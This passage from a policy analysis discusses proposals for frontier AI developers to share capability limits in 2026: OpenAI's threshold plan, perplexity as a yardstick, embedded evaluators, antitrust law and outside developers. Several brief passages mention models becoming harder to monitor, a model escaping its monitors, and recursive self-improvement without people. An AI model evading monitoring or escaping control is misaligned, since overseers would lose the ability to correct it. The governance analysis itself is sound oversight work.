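The companies may rank the outcomes differently. If a company fears a catastrophe enough to prefer that both wait over any other outcome, it will wait as long as it trusts its rival to do the same. A shared rule for companies that only lack trust needs a reliable way for them to check on each other, and in a true prisoner's dilemma it also needs penalties for cheating. The companies' public statements suggest that they only lack trust, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on staying ahead looks more like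 a prisoner's dilemma.

Pachocki writes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace in the meantime, but wants company policies to become mandatory safety standards for continued development. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

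The idea goes back at least to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which suggested that the most advanced developers might one day agree to limit how fast they increase their computing power, and called for public standards on when to stop a training run. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for developers to pause together, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that companies should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In 2026, companies started to propose terms for such agreements.

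### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should limit how far AI can exceed people's abilities and pass each capability threshold only after showing that sufficient safeguards are in place.

The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the argument that limits should apply even if alignment succeeds, because something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. Such limits go further than most company policies, which treat a capable model as acceptable once its safeguards are good enough.

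OpenAI wants the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis by ai-today.org. This would be a demanding first check, because OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. If the trend continues, OpenAI's next models might fail a strict version.

But the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or what a developer must show to pass. As the ai-today.org analysis points out, these are separate judgements. Reviewers can use a score to decide when to look more closely at a model, but they still have to judge whether the monitoring is good enough. An agreement would also have to name the reviewers and whoever can order a pause.

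In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is fair as long as the thresholds have no numerical values and can always be changed, but it would be less fair if someone other than the developer had to agree to each change first.

Westover objects to relying on safety cases to halt development. A developer that plans to stop only near the danger is like a driver who plans to brake at the edge of a cliff, since stopping may take longer than expected. Reviews of particular models also miss some of the damage a company can do, for example if thieves steal its research ideas and use them to build something dangerous elsewhere. Setting thresholds well below the danger and close together reduces the risk of stopping too late. Amodei's proposal for legislation includes another remedy, speed limits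 that would apply even when nobody knows where the danger begins. They are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop their own successors without people.

### Using perplexity to measure the limit

Eight days before the proposal, OpenAI published a candidate for the shared measure. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

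During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Testers give it text that it did not see in training and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens, the log-perplexity is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score is better. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be 0.69.

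KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures this on a dataset of its own internal source code. The table gives the main values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and converts each into the geometric mean probability of the correct token. The conversion assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do.

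| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | The range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities |

One advantage of perplexity for a rule about timing is that developers can forecast it before a training run and measure it during one, so a shared limit could apply before the model has any tools. Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on perplexity also accounts for improvements in efficiency. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks much of the recent acceleration comes from such improvements.

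The main weakness is that perplexity covers only pretraining. OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although over those almost three years the company's models learned to reason at length and became far more capable. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would not have prevented any of this progress. If perplexity were the only limit, a company could stay within it and focus on reinforcement learning. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests, which would have to detect the gains from reinforcement learning.

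Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a model has a total loss of 800 on a text of 1,000 tokens, for a score of 0.80. If another company's model predicts the same text equally well but divides it into 800 tokens, its score is 1.00, slightly worse than GPT-3.5's. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this problem. The companies would also need a common test set that none of them had trained on, and OpenAI's private code can hardly serve as one unless an independent body runs the tests.

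Finally, for perplexity to serve as a capability threshold, a given score would have to correspond to a danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value. Lower perplexity has gone with greater ability in the past, but we can't infer from that the score at which a model could escape its monitors. Perplexity would work better as an alert threshold that triggers dangerous capability evaluations than as the capability threshold itself.

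### Checking that everyone complies

A company that keeps to a limit needs to know that its rivals are doing the same. In September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own and had started working with some evaluators by November. An evaluator with that access could run a secret test set on an unreleased model, or notice that an experiment described as small was using most of the company's computers. A group of evaluators who reported to one body could compare companies without revealing the companies' secrets.

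That last point matters because the relevant facts are commercially sensitive. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's scores shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's assessment of its research speed for a similar reason. Mowshowitz reports that by the end of November, Anthropic had said it preferred capability evaluations to perplexity but had not named a specific alternative.

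The institutions would also have to be built. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI* reviewed an earlier OpenAI blueprint for regulation and found that the company had specified measurement methods, thresholds and assessors in far less detail than its request that federal rules override state ones. OpenAI's November proposal leaves largely the same details unspecified.

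### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to hold back better products could look like one. Good intentions are not automatically a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

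The agreement's legality would depend on its details. Industries often set common technical standards, and a shared test that each company may pass in its own way is easier to defend than a promise that nobody will train a larger model before a certain date. A president's signature on a voluntary accord doesn't suspend the law, and even if the Justice Department chose not to sue, state governments and private companies still could.

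Congress could settle the matter by putting the limits into law or by exempting agreements about safety, so Pachocki's mandatory standards would avoid most of the problem. Voluntary limits are more exposed, but Lehane says OpenAI will pursue them too, with or without government support. A September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, with independent verification, because AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act.

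### Developers outside the agreement

Even a lawful and well-verified agreement covers only those who join. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to increasingly approach today's frontier, so how long the members can wait depends on their lead. If the best outside model has a quarter of the members' time horizon and doubles it every 3.6 months, it will catch up with the waiting members in a little over seven months.

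A seven-month pause is much longer than anything OpenAI tried in 2026. It is long enough to finish many of the safeguards that a single company would have had to rush, but too short for the strongest security against theft. The members could extend the pause by better protecting their weights and research ideas, which would also slow outsiders who depend on copying them. Governments could extend it further by restricting sales of advanced chips, and Amodei wants the United States to maintain its export controls while seeking a safety agreement with China. The two countries have taken a small step toward one with a hotline for reporting incidents.

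An agreement between countries would need checks that don't rely on inviting foreign evaluators into the most secret laboratories. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a dedicated project to develop these checks, including controls built into AI chips. That project would have to start well before any agreement.

Open models are the hardest case because a developer that publishes weights above the limit can't take them back, even if it joins the agreement the next day.
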